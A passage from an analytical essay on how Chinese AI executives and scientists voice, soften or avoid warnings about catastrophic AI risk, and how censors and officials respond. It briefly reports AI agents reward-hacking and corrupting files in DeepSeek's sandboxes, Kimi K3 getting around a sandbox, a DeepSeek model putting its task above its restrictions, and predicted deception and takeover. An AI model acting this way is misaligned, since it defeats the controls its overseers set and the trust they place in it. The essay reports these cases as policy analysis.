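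In the same speech Tang said that Zhipu would probably keep scaling, or training models with more data and computing power. He also thought it possible, and worth exploring, that models could become self-aware. He mainly meant that they could explain their own behaviour, though he added that AI might one day be conscious. Zhou had called conscious machines a threat to the human race, but Tang described them as a research goal, even though he had signed a safety statement.

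Zhang and his company, Zhipu, suffered no visible penalty. As of January 2026, Zhipu had recently listed its shares, and it and Tsinghua University co-hosted the summit where Tang spoke. ChinaTalk describes the company as focused on state customers. Officials who wanted to punish Zhang could have obstructed the listing, as they did with Ant Group's, or bought from other companies.

It is less certain that officials noticed his name among more than 65,000, but the letter itself received attention in China. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, the scientist who had signed the pause letter, about it. The state press thus gave sympathetic coverage to a call for a worldwide ban in February 2026, seven months before it attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

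Zhang's signature comes closer than any of Zhou's warnings to testing whether the state punishes calls for restraint. Suppose he had a 60% chance of going unpunished under a narrow limit, which would penalise calls for China to slow down, and a 95% chance if there were no effective limit. Updating the illustrative probabilities reached after Zhou's case would then raise the probability of no effective limit from 50% to about 62% and lower that of a narrow limit from 47% to about 37%. The 60% is a guess. A reader who thinks that officials overlooked the signature, or did not read a worldwide ban as a demand on China, would use a higher figure and learn less from the case.

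### Chen Deli's three stages

DeepSeek made its first public appearance in almost a year on 7 November 2025, when it sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He sat on a panel about Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a group of admired young technology companies. The other five sent their founders or chief executives. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) reported that Chen told the conference he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity.

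Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) gives a fuller account of his argument, which divides the next 20 years into three stages. For three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period", and technology companies should be evangelists who spread AI's benefits. In five to ten years, AI would start to replace some workers, and companies should become "whistle-blowers". In ten to twenty years, AI might replace most human labour and destabilise society, so companies would have to be "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order.

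Some of the alarm in the English coverage of Chen's remarks comes from the choice of words. Mint quoted him as saying that companies should serve as whistleblowers by "warning society of potential risks", which could include runaway AI. "Whistleblower" also suggests an insider who exposes his employer's secrets. In the Geopolitechs version, companies should tell people which jobs AI threatens and which skills are losing their value. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* translates the same role as "forewarners".

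Chen went beyond ordinary talk of unemployment by arguing that AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass people, whereas earlier inventions were objects that human intelligence used. Zhou had started from a similar idea in 2023 and concluded that the human race was in danger, but Chen's conclusion was that AI might not create enough new jobs to replace those it destroyed. He works on alignment, according to Tech Buzz China's *CHEN Deli (陈德立)* (2026), so he presumably knew the arguments about loss of control, but the reports of his speech don't mention them.

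DIGITIMES reports that he thought a slowdown unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it", and that DeepSeek remained committed to building artificial general intelligence. He suggested that the final measure of AI's success might be whether it could do most human work, which was also the outcome he feared. According to Business Today, he described himself as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society.

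The authorities had reportedly told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval, so Chen probably had permission to appear at a government-organised conference, though officials may not have approved his exact words. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought Chen was encroaching on a topic that Beijing had "spent years trying to bury". If she is right, a forecast of mass unemployment could be more sensitive than one of extinction, since unemployed people can blame the government now. Chen does not seem to have suffered for his forecast, and seven months later Tech Buzz China still listed him as a researcher at DeepSeek.

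### Liang Wenfeng's name on a technical paper

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also seemed to give a warning. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that a paper Liang co-authored "bluntly warns" that agents' behaviour can be untrustworthy. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the paper in question, describes the computing platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests AI agents. The platform puts each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs and edit files, and one unit of the platform handles about three million sandboxes a day.

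The engineers list seven properties that such a platform must cope with, including sudden bursts of demand and jobs that stop halfway. The sixth is that "agent execution is untrustworthy", because agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other work on the same machines. Huang and colleagues also mention reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by cheating. They propose tighter access controls and tools for analysing misbehaviour.

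This is sensible engineering, and the sentence mentions no harm outside DeepSeek's own computers. Liang is the last of more than 100 authors, so it is very weak evidence of his views on catastrophic AI risk. It does show that a leading Chinese developer sees its agents misbehave often enough to design its training platform with the problem in mind.

### Liu Shengyu and the fear of one American company

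Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose post about losing his edge to AI went viral in September 2026, was more afraid of who would own advanced AI than of what it might do by itself. He thought society might move towards one of two extremes. One was communism, in which AI made everyone much better off. The other was a bleak future like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies controlled most resources and nearly everyone else had only weak AI.

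He wrote, in Zhang's translation, that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies", though he admitted he was being dramatic. He proposed supplying the best AI to everyone in an "open and cheap" way, as ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) also reported. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek partly because it releases its models openly.

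In Liu's bad future, a small group of people would still be in charge, so it would be a grave harm but not loss of control in the usual sense. His remedy would also alarm someone worried about runaway AI, since a company can't recall a powerful model once anyone can download it. He came closer to warning of catastrophe when he described the race itself. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, he wrote that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself.

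The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. On 15 September Liu wrote again to say that these were only his personal views and that he hadn't meant the piece to be about how unlikeable Anthropic was. Someone may have asked him to do this, but he could easily have decided to do it himself after his comparison with Hitler went viral. Zhang reports that the original post was still online on 18 September and that DeepSeek had not asked Liu to take it down. State-owned Yicai was among the outlets that covered the post sympathetically.

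Liu's treatment is poor evidence of how the authorities would respond to an unwelcome warning, because his main target was a company that state newspapers were attacking the same week. The passage he cut short is more informative. He stopped when he reached communism because he was worried about the censors, but that worry did not keep him from accusing everyone in his industry, including himself, of joining a self-destructive race.

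### Eric Xu's case for going faster

On 17 September 2026, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters at the company's annual conference in Shanghai that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were. They might therefore, he said, perceive a kind of risk that developers in China could not. He suggested that Chinese companies might have to "speed up their pace" until they noticed those risks too. According to The Standard, which carried Reuters' report, he also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

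This is an unusual form of the low-concern explanation. Xu didn't dismiss the Americans' warnings, and he gave a reason why a Chinese executive could sincerely not share them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, an outside researcher cited in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), agrees about the gap and said that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there was faster and more advanced.

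This doesn't mean that China should speed up. If the risk is serious, a developer that recognises it only on encountering it may do so too late. Chinese companies could also learn from others' accidents, especially as OpenAI had promised that week to disclose unexpected model behaviour regularly. Thorbecke's 2026 column calls a faster race "the wrong answer on both sides of the Pacific".

Xu's premise is doubtful too. DeepSeek's engineers had already described agents that cheat, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox in August. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they resembled the behaviour that worried the Americans. Xu may have been thinking of more extreme risks, but he did not describe them.

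Huawei would benefit if Chinese developers took Xu's advice to go faster. It is the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models, and Xu said the same day that it could not meet demand. He also spoke five days after Amodei's essay appeared, on the day that American congressman Ro Khanna asked Chinese laboratories to help slow frontier development. Calling for faster development was a safe answer, whatever Xu privately believed.

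Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had taken a similar position at the January summit in Beijing. He drew on a conversation with Kimi to argue that giving up artificial general intelligence would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. The summary of his speech doesn't specify which fears he meant.

### A warning about a Chinese model in a state newspaper

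Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that tests other companies' models, published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 in autumn 2026. The assessment found large safety improvements over DeepSeek's earlier models, but also cases in which the model prioritized completing its task over following its restrictions. Global Times interviewed Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, and its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, about the results.

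Li Xiaojian was careful to protect DeepSeek, saying that the test did "not mean that we have identified safety problems specific to DeepSeek" and that he wanted to draw attention to problems that all large models share. Dong's explanation, which was close to Zhou's, was that a model trained on rewards can discover strategies its developers never expected. Such a strategy counts as progress in a controlled setting, but in real use it may cross a limit that people have set.

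Dong also said that if recursive self-improvement became common, supervision might have to cover the development process as well as the finished model. Neither man mentioned extinction or a permanent loss of human control in the interview. They proposed independent testing of models and external monitoring while the models run. Fangcun sells these kinds of services, much as 360 sells defences against the dangers Zhou describes.

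The interview is useful because it appeared in Global Times, which had called the American slowdown plan a Cold War playbook, yet let a Chinese company say that China's best-known model sometimes put its task above human restrictions. This weakens the idea that officials accept warnings only about American AI. But Li Xiaojian softened the criticism and proposed a remedy that would let development continue, so the interview doesn't show that a newspaper would print a harsher judgement.

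### Extinction, Chinese models and restraint

None of these people warned of extinction in their own words while also admitting that Chinese models could cause it and asking Chinese companies to stop. Zhou spoke of a threat to the human race but rejected the pause. Zhang supported a ban that would cover Chinese companies, but did so by signing a statement that others had written. Fangcun's executives named a Chinese model and asked only for better testing.

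Of the sitting chief executives discussed here, Zhang also came closest to asking China to slow down. He asked every country not to build one future kind of AI, which is much less than asking Chinese companies to train smaller models or delay their next ones. None of the other executives went that far, and nobody blamed Chinese policy for the danger.

A narrow political limit would produce this pattern, since executives would avoid the one combination that might get them into trouble. Competition could also produce it, because a Chinese executive who proposed a slower pace would be asking to stay behind, whereas Amodei could propose one while his company was among the leaders. Xu's and Yang's remarks fit the competitive explanation well, because both men run companies that gain from faster progress and neither treated risk as a forbidden subject.

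The cases also differ in how much they demanded of the speaker. Adding a signature takes little effort, and an engineer can call his opinions personal in a way that a chairman can't. Of the people who named the gravest harms, only Zhou explained at length and in his own words why he was worried.

| Speaker and post | Date and occasion | Harm named | Whose AI | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
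| Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360 | 2023 to 2026, speeches and interviews | Threat to the human race; later, loss of control | First OpenAI's, later all models | Keep building; security products and guard agents | Kept his CPPCC seat and platform |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu | March 2024, Beijing statement | Catastrophic or existential risks | Any country's | Red lines that governments enforce | No visible penalty |
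| Zhang Peng | October 2025, superintelligence statement | Loss of control, possible extinction | Any country's | Worldwide ban until proven safe | Zhipu listed its shares by January 2026 |
| Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (AsiaInfo) | March 2024, Beijing statement | Catastrophic or existential risks | Any country's | Red lines that governments enforce | Not known |
| Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu | September 2024, Venice statement | Global risks from advanced AI | Any country's | International agreements and safety guarantees | Still in his post in January 2026 |
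| Chen Deli, DeepSeek researcher | November 2025, World Internet Conference | Mass unemployment, social disorder | AI in general | Companies warn and protect the public | Still listed at DeepSeek in June 2026 |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | September 2026, last of more than 100 authors of a paper | Damage to files and computing systems | Agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes | Access controls | Not known |
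| Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek engineer | September 2026, WeChat post | A few companies control advanced AI | Anthropic's above all | Open, cheap AI for everyone | Post still online days later; friendly coverage |
| Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei | September 2026, Huawei conference | Unspecified risks at the frontier | American models | Chinese companies may need to speed up | Not known |
| Li Xiaojian, chief executive of Fangcun AI | Autumn 2026, Global Times interview | Models that put tasks above restrictions | DeepSeek's as the example | Independent testing | Not known |

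## Scientists who said more than the executives

Zeng Yi, the scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the pause letter, went further in 2023 than any of the executives. He warned in his own words that AI could end the human race, and he told Chinese newspaper readers why developers should pause training more powerful models for six months. He and other scientists are a useful comparison because they discussed the same danger but had no technology company to protect.

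### Zeng Yi's case for a pause

*Wenhui Bao*, a Party-run daily in Shanghai, gave a page to the dangers of AI on 12 May 2023. In its interview *对话曾毅* ("A dialogue with Zeng Yi", 2023), the reporter asked Zeng why he thought the pause was necessary. Zeng answered that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He said AI companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months of preparation was much better than none, though too short to think the risks through and guard against them. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

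Zeng did not share Zhou's belief that chatbots would soon wake up. He told Wenhui Bao that current AI only appeared intelligent and had no real understanding. Three weeks later, in Global Times, he argued that this lack of understanding was itself dangerous. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, provides the full essay as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. In it, Zeng distinguishes a long-term threat to human existence from a short-term one. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants and compete with them for resources. In the short term, a system that does not know what life and death are might threaten human survival without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time. Such a system could also worsen hatred between groups or control lethal weapons.

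Zeng thought the short-term threat more pressing. His argument was better than the one Zhou made that year, because it didn't require a machine to become conscious. But he never explained how a chatbot's mistake could kill everyone, or why anyone would give such an unreliable system the power to do so. He proposed extreme stress tests and a global AI safety committee that would include every country.

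Global Times had led with Zhou's rejection of the pause letter in March, but in June it printed an essay by Zeng defending both the letter and the extinction statement, which he had signed. He made the essay easier for a state newspaper to accept by insisting that both texts were meant to keep AI's development "steady and healthy", not to impede it. In July he briefed the UN Security Council at the meeting where China's ambassador spoke of a runaway horse. According to MIRI, Zeng said there was a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

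*Wenhui Bao* printed Zeng's view on the same page as that of Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who said people need not worry too much because societies had repeatedly adapted to dangerous technologies. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars sold widely, he said, and were still adding safety devices more than a century later. The newspaper presented the danger as something experts could disagree about.

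Zeng's career did not suffer. When he wrote his Global Times essay, he led a laboratory at the academy's Institute of Automation and sat on a national AI governance committee. In November 2025 he still worked at the institute and also headed a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, according to a notice from Beijing Normal University's Liu Chao laboratory. That month he and a Cambridge professor launched an international research network on AI.

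In the interview with a People's Daily commentator that China Daily excerpted in February 2026, Zeng still said it was "better to slow down a bit" and make superintelligence safe first. Developers now teach models human values largely by having people rate the models' answers, and Zeng expected this method to fail on a superintelligence. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could then be catastrophic. He added that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent its reckless development, but he did not single out China, which is one of them.

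Huang Tiejun, another scientist at a state-backed institution, also signed the pause letter. He was a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had been among the first organisations in China to build large language models. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang claimed in a mid-2025 interview that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared, and considers the claim implausible. By then Huang sounded more like Zhou than Zeng, saying in the same interview that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield rather than a blunter spear.

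### Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's top prize. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". At the time, he was one of the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

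That October Yao signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute confirmed. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed it too, but officials are less likely to have overlooked Yao's signature, because he represents China in international discussions of AI safety. MIRI still listed him among the association's leaders six months later.

Zhang Ya-Qin belongs partly to both groups, as he was president of Baidu until 2019 and then became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement of May 2023, as a Tsinghua professor and dean. That October he, Yao and two Western scientists convened the first of the dialogues between Chinese and Western experts. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned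 that uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". In 2025 he also signed the superintelligence statement, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported.

Zhang Ya-Qin left Baidu three years before ChatGPT appeared, when few executives anywhere were talking about extinction. If he spoke more freely after leaving, his job there may have held him back, but his views may also have changed because the technology did. A better test of whether employment keeps executives quiet would be one who knew about ChatGPT, stayed silent at his company and then spoke soon after leaving it.

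Moving to a university did not make Zhang Ya-Qin a pessimist either. In June 2024 he published *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), in which he called AI the greatest technological force for change of the era and looked forward to agents that plan their own tasks, write code and improve themselves to a high degree. Three months earlier, the dialogues he had helped to found had produced a call to prohibit systems that improve themselves autonomously. These positions are compatible only if people approve each improvement. Zhang could evidently sign warnings of extinction and still promote the industry, so an executive who shared his views would not have had to choose between the two.

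Their university publicised these activities. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reported that both men had signed a declaration at the fifth dialogue, in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, told Chinese readers that within a year attackers with limited skills might have some of the hacking abilities of states. The warning was about criminals and terrorists using AI, so it was less politically awkward than a call to ban superintelligence.

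### Gao Wen's answer to the Americans

Other senior scientists disagree with Zeng. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, stated their position most clearly at a forum in Hong Kong that opened on 2 December 2026. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had by then published new essays on the speed of AI progress, and both said their companies had recently slowed development internally. Gao replied that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* ("Chinese experts reject Western calls to slow AI development", 2026) quotes him at greater length, opposing restrictions imposed "only because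 of one fear or another".

Gao would still limit systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed the bounds their designers had set, which is close to what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin wanted to prevent. Zeng would slow down before such a system exists because nobody is ready for it, while Gao would keep building and restrict the dangerous systems themselves.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, said that companies might not know beforehand which model would cross the limits. If he is right, regulators following Gao's plan could act too late. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, answered the Americans differently. He said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted the law to require companies to report accidents.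 The aviation comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because regulators can study a crash and correct the fault, but nobody could do that after human extinction.

Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance", 2026) reported general calls for cooperation and trustworthy AI, but quoted neither Gao's remark nor Xue's warning. Someone who relied on the state news agency would not have known that the forum had discussed a slowdown.

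### From scientists to executives

If the authorities had forbidden all talk of AI catastrophe in 2023, a Party-run newspaper like *Wenhui Bao* would have been one of the least likely places to print it. Its editors could have misjudged the rules once, but Global Times then published Zeng's essay, and he went on to gain positions. It is therefore very unlikely that either human extinction or a pause was a forbidden subject for everyone that year.

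A scientist might still have got into trouble for asking China to give something up. Zhou pointed out that the pause would have done little harm to Chinese companies at first. Zeng criticised AI companies in general, without naming a Chinese one or blaming the government.

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes experts who see the Chinese government's push for speed in AI as a cause of uncoordinated competition between provinces, and finds that the leadership increasingly takes academics' and engineers' worries about AI into account. Their complaints concern waste and social problems rather than catastrophe, but they make it harder to believe that officials punish every expert who criticises AI policy.

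We can learn about executives from Zeng's treatment only to the extent that officials apply the same rules to scientists and executives. Before we count his case, the illustrative probabilities are about 37% for a narrow limit and 62% for no effective limit. Suppose Zeng had a 50% chance of going unpunished under a narrow limit that covered scientists, and a 95% chance if the limit exempted scientists or there was no effective limit. His case would then lower the probability of a narrow limit to about 24% if we were certain that the same rules applied to both groups, but only to about 31% if we thought scientists were as likely to be exempt as covered.

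Some evidence suggests the same rules applied. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* names Chen Yongli, the founder of a start-up called Edgenesis, among the signatories of the pause letter. Another signatory, surnamed Cai, thought people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew their expectations, which is close to Zhou's forecast. Although Chen signed, Edgenesis works on connecting devices to the internet, so he was not offering to stop his own main business. Officials also had much less reason to notice him than the head of Baidu or Alibaba.

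Scientists' established place in policy debates, which Sheehan noted, also sets them apart from executives. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that Chinese academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. A scientist who warns officials about AI is doing what they expect of him, but an executive who gives the same warning may seem to be neglecting his job of building the technology, even if no rule forbids such warnings.

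### Money, diplomacy and timing

The difference could also be commercial. Zeng would have lost no customers in a pause, while a chatbot maker who called for one would have had to explain to investors why he wanted to stop improving his product. The careers of Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen fit this account. Zhou led AI at the online retailer JD.com before he became head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Zhou has thought about human-level AI since 2016 but began to discuss its safety publicly only more recently. He now argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate.

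Some scientists, however, have commercial interests too. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Like Zhou Hongyi, he had a product that addressed the danger he described. The relevant commercial difference may therefore be whether people profit from faster AI, rather than whether they are executives or scientists.

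The state may also tolerate worried scientists because they are useful abroad. Singer and colleagues find that the safety association mainly represents China in international discussions, and that the government probably backs it mostly to have a part in them. The association does not appear to test Chinese models for danger itself. The scientists' usefulness abroad helps explain why Yao could warn of existential risk in 2025, and why he kept his role after signing the call for a ban.

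A wish to deceive foreigners is a poor explanation for Zeng's interview with *Wenhui Bao*, which he gave in Chinese to a Shanghai newspaper almost two years before the association's launch. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that deceiving foreigners can hardly be the main purpose of other researchers' warnings, since many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no English publicity. The government may have found a diplomatic use for these scientists only after they had been warning people at home for years.

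The subject was still open three years after Zeng defended a pause, so his freedom to do so may not have depended on speaking before officials had settled on a position. In March 2026, China Daily published an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan about the risks of agents (*Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) prepared a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), for the conference at which Xi spoke that July. The state press had published Zeng's advice to slow down in February, so if officials' attitude to such advice hardened, it probably did so after that.

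The most likely turning point is September 2026, when state newspapers attacked Amodei's proposal. No scientist in China is known to have publicly called for a slowdown since then, though a call made in a lecture or on social media could easily have gone unreported abroad. Gao's and Gong's remarks in December fit a harder line, but both men may always have held these views. Xue's warning the same day suggests that scientists could still discuss losing control of AI, even if asking Chinese developers to slow down had become more difficult.

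## Speech that was punished or deleted, and experiments on censorship

No visible penalty followed any of the warnings about AI discussed so far. The Chinese technology executives who got into serious trouble after speaking in public had spoken about other subjects. Their cases and research on deleted posts help show which features make a speech dangerous for the speaker, and a warning of AI catastrophe could have any of them.

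### Jack Ma's speech and Wang Xing's poem

By October 2020 Jack Ma had retired from his corporate posts, but he still controlled Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba. On 24 October he told a finance summit in Shanghai that Beijing's emphasis on preventing systemic financial risks might have missed the point, according to the South China Morning Post (2020). He doubted that the Basel Accords, the international rules on banks' capital, were right for China, and he told banks to stop operating like pawnshops. In a translation printed by the Newcastle Herald, an Australian newspaper, he also said that Chinese "supervision" was "sorely lacking" and compared the regulators' approach to running an airport like a railway station. Some of China's top regulators heard the speech, according to The Asset.

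The public liked the speech. Two days later, Mowbray (2020) reported in *Trending in China* that it had been trending on social media under the hashtag "Jack Ma dares say it". On 2 November, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended its part of Ant's $35 billion share sale, two days before trading was due to start, Fortune (2020) reported. The sale would have been the largest in history.

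The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* cites the regulators' meeting with Ant's leaders and a change in financial technology regulation. In *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*, Hackett (2020) found this explanation vague. *Abrupt halt to Ant IPO stuns investors in S'pore and abroad* (Leong, 2020) reports observers' view that Ma's criticism "could have provoked" the regulators.

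The regulators also had reasons independent of the speech. They had warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, which would probably have made its shares worth less than buyers were about to pay. James Cheng, of the National University of Singapore's business school, told Leong that the core issue was how the financial sector divided profits and risks. But officials who had long planned such limits could have announced them well before the week of the sale. The speech therefore probably influenced when the regulators acted, and perhaps how harshly, though outsiders cannot tell whether they would have allowed the sale if Ma had said nothing.

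Ma criticized the regulators over the rules for his own industry, in front of some of them, days before a sale that they could stop. An AI executive would do something similar if he called the internet regulator's safety checks worthless just before it decided whether to register his company's model. A general warning that AI might one day escape human control does none of this.

Ma did not address Ant again until its 20th anniversary, according to Zhou Xin's *Jack Ma makes rare speech at Ant Group’s 20th anniversary*. Ma predicted a future driven by AI and said he expected "more miracles" from the company. He may well have meant it, but an optimistic speech about AI was also a safe way to return.

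Wang Xing, the founder of the food-delivery company Meituan, was less direct. In May 2021 he posted a Tang dynasty poem about China's first emperor, who burned books to prevent dissent and whose dynasty then fell to rebels who did not read. Many people took it as criticism of the government, which was then cracking down on technology companies, and Meituan's shares fell sharply. Wang deleted the post and said he had meant that the most dangerous business rivals are often the ones nobody expects.

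That October the market regulator fined Meituan about 3.4 billion yuan for monopolistic practices. The poem cannot have caused the investigation, which began in April, before Wang posted it. There is little sign that it increased the fine, which was 3% of the company's annual domestic sales, compared with 4% for Alibaba. Investors punished the company sooner, because they feared what officials might do. An executive who talked about human extinction might fear the same reaction from shareholders, even if he had no reason to expect officials to object.

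### Deleted posts about AI

Chinese censors have also removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving after the crashes attracted widespread attention online, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). The article mentions this in a single sentence and does not say which crashes were involved, how many posts censors removed or who ordered the deletions.

Officials may have been protecting public optimism about AI, but a carmaker might also have complained to the platform, or officials might have worried that bereaved families would organise. The same article describes two complaints about AI and mentions no action against the people who made them. The founder of a leading video game company wrote that ByteDance's new video generator would pose "unprecedented challenges" to intellectual property law, and a feminist group drew attention to tutorials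 on Chinese social media for making sexual deepfakes. Both complaints were about harm from AI in China, but neither was about a recent crash.

A leaked order would be better evidence than a deletion, because it would show what officials wanted rather than what a moderator decided. The website China Digital Times publishes such orders, and the scholar Tai analysed 1,403 of them. But *The Dilemma of Criticism* (2018), a study of Chinese media censorship, points out that anonymous journalists supply the orders, so the collection is not a random sample and its accuracy is hard to check. Even a genuine order to play down AI's effect on jobs would be little evidence of how officials treat warnings about extinction.

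In September 2025 the internet regulator began a more general two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative emotions, including those that spread panic or claim that hard work is useless. A forecast that AI will kill everyone could easily fall under such a rule. Yet Chen Deli's pessimistic speech and the news that Zhang Peng had signed the call to ban superintelligence both came during the campaign, and neither man faced visible consequences. The regulator was therefore probably not applying the rule to every grim prediction about AI. It may have been more concerned with online influencers than with conference speakers.

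Officials also tolerated a lot of open criticism of China's AI boom. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned in 2025 against "blindly rushing" into AI and said that provinces duplicating one another's work could end up with bad debts. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said that large models were overhyped. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, so critics of local waste could then claim to agree with him.

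In November 2023 Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, suggested that Chinese developers should build fewer foundation models, the general models on which other companies build applications. He called the repeated development of such models a "tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu had its own foundation model, so his advice applied mostly to its competitors. Li was worried about waste rather than catastrophe, but his remark shows that an executive could publicly question how much of this work Chinese companies should do.

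### The doomsday story without China

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and other American forecasters, describes a race between companies in the United States and China to build superintelligence. Chinese spies steal an American model, and in one of the two endings AI kills everyone. A Chinese editor who wanted to publish the story therefore had to make separate decisions about the catastrophe and the political material about China.

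AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, kept the predictions of catastrophe, but AI Frontiers reports that it left out everything about China. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which superintelligence would take over the world and humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The timeline ended in December 2027, with only a few months left for humans to control their own future. Sina Finance and The Paper, which had reported Zhou's forecast in 2023, carried the article.

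Other publishers made changes similar to AI Era's. Wall Street News, a financial news service, translated almost all of an essay on AI risk by Amodei but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. It kept the essay's general warnings about authoritarian misuse of AI, so the editors seem to have been concerned mainly with the accusation against the Party. A headhunting firm that translated the essay replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

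Competition between the United States and China came up in 60% of the Chinese sources on *AI 2027*, but in only 18% of those on Amodei's essay. The difference could mean that editors found an accusation against the Party more sensitive than a story about a race. Or the race may simply have been harder to leave out of coverage of *AI 2027*, because it drives the plot. Since 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned the race, there was no effective ban on mentioning it.

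According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made the cuts themselves, since readers in mainland China could open the original essays freely and some Chinese sources discussed the politics. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The coverage is therefore better evidence of what editors considered risky or dull than of what the state had forbidden.

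Chinese articles about *AI 2027* probably had more than a million readers in total, so the censors can hardly have missed all of them. That is still good evidence that the authorities did not ban the subject of human extinction. But the editors were reporting an American forecast, which is safer than making one, and a Chinese executive who said the same thing about his own company's model would not have that protection.

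### What censors removed in 2011 and 2013

Three political scientists at Harvard, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, studied deletions on a much larger scale. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts.

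The censors removed about 13% of posts. A topic's sensitivity made less difference than one might expect. The censors deleted 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16% to 17% of posts on the rest.

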